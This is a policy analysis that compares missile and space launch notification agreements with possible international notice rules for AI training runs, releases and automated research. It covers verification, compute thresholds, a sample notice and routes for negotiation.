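| Part | US–Soviet, 1988 | Hague Code, 2002 | India–Pakistan, 2005 | Russia–China, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any ICBM or SLBM launch | Ballistic missile and space launches | Flight tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | Missiles above 2,000 km range in listed directions, and all space launches |
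| Content | Date, launch area, impact area | Class, launch window, launch area, direction | Dates, and a statement that the test respects the distance rules | Category, launch area, date and time, plus impact area or bearing |
| Lead time | At least 24 hours | No deadline | At least three days before the window | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Channel | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Online platform run by Austria | Foreign ministries and high commissions | Direct, between the two governments |
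| Recipients | The other party | All subscribing states | The other party | The other party |
| Legal status | Legally binding | Politically binding | Legally binding | Legally binding |
| Means of noticing a missing or false notice | Satellites and radars on both sides | Satellites and radars of the few members that have them | Radars and public warnings | Satellites and radars on both sides |
| In use in 2026? | Yes | Yes, unevenly | Yes, with disputes | Yes, extended to 2030 |

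Four other arrangements either failed or never became a standing duty.

| Part | US–Russian data center and notices, 2000 | China's Pacific notices, 2024 and 2026 | UN experts' list, 2013 | EU space code, 2014 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Most ballistic missile launches and all space launches | China's own choice | Launches, risky maneuvers, dangerous re-entries, emergencies, break-ups | Much the same events |
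| Content | Class, time, launch area and direction, plus live sensor data | Not public | Mostly unspecified | Mostly unspecified |
| Lead time | 24 hours to 30 days | A few hours to just under 24 | "In a timely manner" | "In a timely manner" |
| Channel | Joint center in Moscow | Not public | Any | Diplomatic channels or a shared database |
| Recipients | The two parties, later perhaps others | Governments China selects | Mostly states at risk | States at risk |
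| Legal status | Signed memoranda | No commitment | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Means of noticing a missing or false notice | Sensors on both sides, with shared data | Foreign satellites and public warnings | Telescopes and tracking radars | The same, plus consultations |
| In use in 2026? | No, the center never opened | Two notices and no promise of a third | In part, but nobody counts | No, the EU never opened it for subscription |

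### What the lasting rules have in common

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined rules last when they address a real security concern, while broader and more intrusive systems often fail. Much of the evidence supports this. A government can comply with any of the four working rules by sending a message, whereas the US–Russian data center would have needed 16 Americans and 19 Russians to staff a building in Moscow around the clock, plus 62 Russian support staff. NATO and Russia got further with another joint system, the Cooperative Airspace Initiative, which combined data from radar stations in Norway, Turkey and Russia so that both sides could track hijacked airliners. It began operating in 2011 and ended in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

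The rules that have lasted are also separate from larger disputes. In April 2025 the US State Department reported that the 1988 agreement and the one on major exercises "remain in force independent of New START". Alberque and colleagues write that Russia notified the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024, while Washington was arming Ukraine.

Two cases don't fit this pattern. The Hague Code is broad and vague, yet its members have kept it going for 24 years. The other case shows that even a modest, narrow measure needs both governments to want it. China and India agreed in 2006 on a hotline between their heads of government, but it still does not work, even though they promised to fix it after their soldiers fought on the border in 2020.

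Eight cases are too few to prove much. Three of the working rules are bilateral, and all three have lasted. But if each had only an even chance of surviving this long, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three did. The cases also aren't independent, since Russia and China copied their wording on submarine launch areas from the 1988 agreement. Governments that already want notices may also find it easier to agree on a short text and stick to it, in which case the text's length explains little about why the rules lasted. The data center's failure has at least four possible causes (taxes, liability, missile defense and lack of interest), and one case isn't enough to tell which of them mattered.

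Survival is also a low standard, because a rule can last for decades with a gap in it. The 1988 agreement, the Hague Code and the India–Pakistan agreement all leave out the step that failed in Russia in 1995, when Norway's notice reached the foreign ministry but not the radar crew.

### Which AI activities resemble a launch

A launch is easy to announce because it is a single event, other countries can see it within minutes, a state controls or licenses it, and a government can describe it without giving away secrets. AI activities only partly share these features.

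| Activity | Single event? | Visible to outsiders? | Under state control or license? | Describable without revealing secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile or space launch | Yes | Yes, within about a minute | Yes | Yes |
| Large training run | Mostly | The site is, the run is not | Rarely, though EU law requires notice | In part |
| Internal deployment | No, it spreads through a company | No | No, though California receives summaries | In part |
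| Public release | Yes | Yes, at once | Rarely, though China expects registration | Yes |
| Automated research | No, it grows by degrees | No | No | Hardly |

A training run has a planned start, but the developer may pause it after a fault, restart it from a saved copy, or resume training a finished model months later. A rule would have to specify when a continuation counts as a new run.

Internal deployment has a less clear starting point. A company might give a new model to 50 researchers in one week and to its whole staff a month later, and neither step would be visible from abroad. Negotiators could choose an artificial trigger, such as the first day more than 100 employees use the model, but a company could keep the number of users just below the threshold.

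Automated research has no starting point. If AI systems do a fifth of a company's research this year and half of it next year, there is no day on which to send a notice. The Hague Code's annual declaration is a better model here than its launch notices, because a government can report the level of automation once a year without identifying an event. Even a rough figure would be sensitive, since competitors could see from it how fast the company expects to improve.

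Public release is the AI activity best suited to advance notice. Everyone can see it, the developer chooses the date, and most of what a notice would contain becomes public anyway. A few days' warning that a company will release a model unusually good at finding software flaws would let another country's banks and power companies repair some of those flaws before the release. The main drawback is that a leaked release date helps competitors.

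That example also shows that notification would serve a different purpose for AI. Nobody has to decide within ten minutes whether a training run is an attack, as a missile warning crew must with a launch, and an operating data center doesn't look like an attack. A government could still misread a rival's AI program, but more slowly. For instance, it could conclude from new construction that the rival is close to a decisive lead, then cut its own safety tests to catch up.

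The 2013 United Nations space report divided transparency measures into those about capabilities and those about behavior. A launch notice is about behavior, since it announces what a government will do on a certain day. Notice of an AI training run is mostly about capability, or what a country will soon be able to do, and rivals guard such information much more closely.

According to Alberque and colleagues, launch notices work when both sides worry about each other's missiles, want to avoid escalation, point warning systems at each other, and prefer predictability to secrecy. The United States and China meet some of these conditions for AI. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the former US official David Edelman describes the two countries' "mutual anxiety" about what AI could do to their security. But neither country is known to have an AI warning center where staff could check a notice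 against sensor data, and AI companies generally prefer secrecy.

The closest AI counterpart to a missile test may be an exercise in which a company or an army lets AI agents practice finding weaknesses across the open internet, a narrower activity than a training run. Foreign network defenders would see the traffic within minutes and might mistake it for preparation for an attack. Advance notice with dates, internet addresses and a telephone number would serve almost exactly the same purpose as a launch notice and would reveal little about the model.

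### What outsiders can detect

Outsiders have little sign of when a missile will launch, but the launch is unmistakable after ignition. By contrast, they can watch a large AI data center being built for a year or more and then have great difficulty telling when an important run begins.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher and colleagues, explains why AI data centers are hard to hide. Satellites and aircraft can photograph them, and the chips give off enough heat to produce a distinctive thermal image. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, so it needs large transmission lines, which operators seem unlikely to have buried. Governments can also share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive. Chip purchases also leave records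 in the inventories of buyers and sellers.

None of this shows what the chips are computing. A steady load of several hundred megawatts could come from one huge training run, fifty small ones, or millions of customers using a finished model. A developer could also split a run between sites.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say a verifier would have to check that declared computing was what its owner said it was and that no computing went undeclared. They describe six methods. Three rely on equipment: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and intelligence work. They treat satellite images as only a supplement.

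The methods based on people could start soonest, but how well they work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. A verifier could learn more from the equipment, though Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around it until engineers make substantial progress. The equipment would also need more access than any launch agreement in the tables above requires, except the one for the data center that never opened.

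### How fast a large cluster passes a threshold

Suppose a company has a cluster of 500,000 chips. Each can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and in practice the run uses 40 percent of that capacity. The cluster then delivers

500,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

Dividing a threshold by this speed gives the time the cluster needs to reach it. Dividing a year by that time gives the most such runs the cluster could complete in a year, one after another.

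| Threshold | Time to reach it | Most runs in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.6 hours | About 1,580 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.3 days | About 158 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 23 days | About 16 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 231 days | 1 |

With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the one in the EU's AI Act, this one cluster could in principle generate almost five times as many notices in a year as there were orbital launches worldwide in 2025. Most would concern models of no interest to a foreign government, and officials would stop reading them. With a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same cluster could generate at most 16 notices a year, and probably far fewer, because companies also use their chips to run experiments and serve customers.

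The speed also affects how to count the lead time. A notice due 24 hours before a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP would have to go out about 18 hours before training even started. A notice due 24 hours before a model passes 10²⁷ FLOP could wait until the 22nd day of the run. If a company had two weeks after passing a threshold to give notice, the cluster could add another 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The simplest solution is to require notice a set time before the start of any run that the developer plans to take above the threshold.

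The lead time can be short. If a government announces a run of 10²⁷ FLOP a day before it begins, the other side still has 24 days before training reaches that total, and usually longer before anyone uses the model. A week's notice would leave time to ask questions before the run starts.

### A draft notice

In this invented case, an American company plans a run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the same cluster, which would take about 35 days. The United States and China have agreed to announce runs above 10²⁷ FLOP at least seven days ahead. The notice gives ranges instead of exact figures so that it reveals less.

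| Field | Invented entry | What a rival could learn | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Training of a general-purpose AI model | A major new model is on its way | Nothing, until the release |
| Size | 1 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Roughly how much the company is investing | Whether the site's power use allows a run of this size |
| Start | March 1–14, 2027 | When the run will begin, within two weeks | Perhaps a change in power use |
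| Expected length | Three to ten weeks | The earliest date the model could be ready | Whether high power use lasts that long |
| Location | One site in the central United States | Which few sites to watch | Whether a large enough site exists there |
| Responsible office | A named US government office with a telephone number | Whom to call, but not which company | Whether someone answers |
| Safety steps | Tests for cyber and biological risks before internal use | That the developer plans such tests | Nothing, unless the company shares results |
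| Next message | Within 48 hours after the run ends or the company cancels it | When to stop expecting the run | Very little |

The two-week start window and the message at the end come from the Russia–China agreement. The notice leaves out the model's design, training data and code, and the number of chips. It also has no equivalent of a missile's direction, because developers can only forecast what a model will be able to do, whereas a launch officer knows where the missile should come down.

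Chinese analysts could check the announced size with arithmetic. Suppose they estimate from power lines and thermal images that the site uses 600 to 900 megawatts. If they assume 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site has 400,000 to 600,000 chips. If they guess that the run uses 30 to 50 percent of the chips' capacity, the site could perform between 9 × 10²⁶ and 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 35 days. The announced range is therefore plausible.

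But the same readings would fit if the site spent those 35 days serving customers, or if the company ran a second, unannounced project in another state. The analysts can rule out little more than an announced run that is too big for its site.

### Racing and sabotage

A notice could make an AI race worse. An official in Beijing who reads that an American company will start its biggest training run in March can give that date to superiors who are deciding whether to spend more or test less. Silence is also risky, because the official can already see the data center and may assume the worst. A notice may calm people if the run is smaller or later than Beijing feared. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how far apart the two countries believe they are. Launch notices offer little guidance on this, since a missile test seldom changes who is ahead.

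Sabotage is a more concrete worry. Notice of a training run gives a hostile intelligence service a date and a short list of sites. An intruder could corrupt the training data or damage the power supply, and a long run stays exposed for weeks, whereas a missile flight is over in half an hour. Launch notices raise only the milder problem of helping rivals collect data on a test.

Negotiators could leave the location out of the notice, or have the notice arrive just after the run begins. Either change would help a little. A serious intelligence service probably knows the largest sites already, so it would mainly learn the timing from the notice, and the company has to defend those sites anyway.

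An AI notification agreement might copy the clause that lets Russia and China each withhold notice of two missile launches a year. Two is a small exception for a country that tests missiles as often as China does. But a country might have only two or three training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so the same clause could exempt most or all of them.

### False and missing notices

The main weakness of an AI notice is that a government could lie or stay silent without being caught. If a country secretly trains a model at a site it has described as a cloud computing center, satellites will not detect the training run as they would a missile launch. Other governments may not find out until the model appears, if they find out at all.

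Part of the answer is that lying about a run of this size would take the cooperation of many people, because engineers, managers, chip suppliers and regulators would all know something about it. If domestic law required the company to notify its own government first, the company could also face penalties for giving a false figure. This would not protect a rival if the company and its government agreed to lie together.

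A true notice can be useful even without proof. A government that wants its notice to be believed can add electricity records, allow a visit, or let specialists question the developer. Notices would therefore help governments that want to be understood, but they would do very little to expose a secret program. Leaders who treated the absence of a notice as evidence of inactivity would be worse off than leaders who had no agreement.

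### Companies and their governments

In the Brookings discussion, Edelman points out that "there is no state monopoly on AI" and that intergovernmental talks generally leave companies out.

Governments have solved this problem for commercial spaceflight by licensing private launches, so they can announce them. The United States would need a similar domestic law, which it lacks, to back a promise to announce training runs. The EU would need a rule for passing developers' notices on to foreign governments.

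It may also be unclear who should announce a training run. An American company could rent a cluster in the Persian Gulf from a local firm, much as a German rocket company may launch from Norway. The country where the chips are could send the notice, since it can inspect the building and the electricity bills, and the company's home government could send a copy. Without such a rule, companies would have a reason to train in countries outside the agreement.

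### Thresholds that go out of date

The US–Soviet trigger has hardly aged because an ICBM in 2026 is recognizably the same kind of object as one in 1988, but a compute threshold becomes outdated quickly. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027 would need only 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030. The cluster in the example could then train it in under three days without any notice. Runs above the old threshold also become routine as chips get cheaper.

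Size is also only a stand-in for danger. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), verifiers have to rely on it because people understand the dangers too poorly for a direct ban on dangerous development to work. Baker and colleagues add that a government could prove it stayed below a limit without reducing the underlying risk.

The two governments could put the threshold in an annex and review it every year, but the EU's experience suggests that the power to change a threshold may go unused. An expiry date would put more pressure on the governments, since they would have to agree on a new threshold or lose the rule.

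A second trigger for notice could be test results, such as a model's success at breaking into practice networks. This would cover small but capable models. But test results are available only after at least part of the training, so they suit a notice before deployment better than one before training.

### Negotiating routes

**A bilateral rule** would suit notices that contain sensitive information, such as the size and timing of training runs, because only two governments have to agree to the rule and only those two can leak the information. The United States and China could begin with the AI incident channel, once it works, and add advance notices later, as Washington and Moscow did with their risk reduction centers.

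Two states can also sign a notification agreement that doesn't require them to notify each other. In 2014 the US and Chinese militaries signed a memorandum on announcing major military activities, but Alberque and colleagues note that it contains no specific duty to announce any. It is a framework for voluntary exchanges, which the two sides would have to negotiate separately. An AI rule should therefore specify from the start at least one event that triggers a notice and a deadline for sending it, even if the threshold is so high that notices are rare.

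Preparation matters too. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings, called the 2024 talks in Geneva "shambolic". Brookings and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security for seven years. Participants in such talks could draft definitions and a sample notice, and either government could disown them if they caused trouble.

The weakness of this route is that other governments stay in the dark, even about models that will affect their own countries.

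**An open code**, like the Hague Code, would suit information that a government could almost publish, since more than a hundred others would receive it. This includes notices of public releases and annual declarations about national AI rules, large data centers and automated research. Countries without large clusters could file a short form, as most Hague Code members do. But if the main AI powers stayed out, as China has stayed out of the Hague Code, the code could produce very few useful notices even with many members.

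A UN list of voluntary measures is the best way to settle on common terms. The 2013 UN space group had only 15 experts, but all five permanent members of the Security Council took part, according to Secure World Foundation's *UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on Space TCBMs Fact Sheet* (2014). The experts thought states would be more likely to adopt measures worked out multilaterally. A similar group for AI could define "training run", "internal deployment" and "serious incident", and recommend that every country name a contact point. It would probably not set deadlines, which the space experts also left out.

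Speed is another problem. Edelman doubts that international organizations can keep up with AI when national governments already struggle to. He also notes that many countries want a single body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly because they feel that others write the AI rules they receive. A UN list would at least let them help word it.

**A text drafted by one bloc** is the fastest to write and the easiest to keep precise, and it would suit a trial among allies. The EU already has a legal definition, a threshold and an office that receives notices, so it could exchange summaries with Britain, Japan and South Korea and find out which fields anyone uses. For missiles, Alberque and colleagues suggest a similar exchange among the United States, Britain and France, which would put pressure on Russia and China to take part.

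Other countries objected when the EU presented its space code as a finished text, and China would probably react the same way to an AI code written in Brussels or Washington. A bloc that hopes for wider membership would do better to share its experience and draft a new text with the countries it wants to join.

Governments can also reuse wording from one route in another, as they have done with launch notices. If the United States and China agreed on five or six fields for an AI notice, other governments could copy them without renegotiating them.
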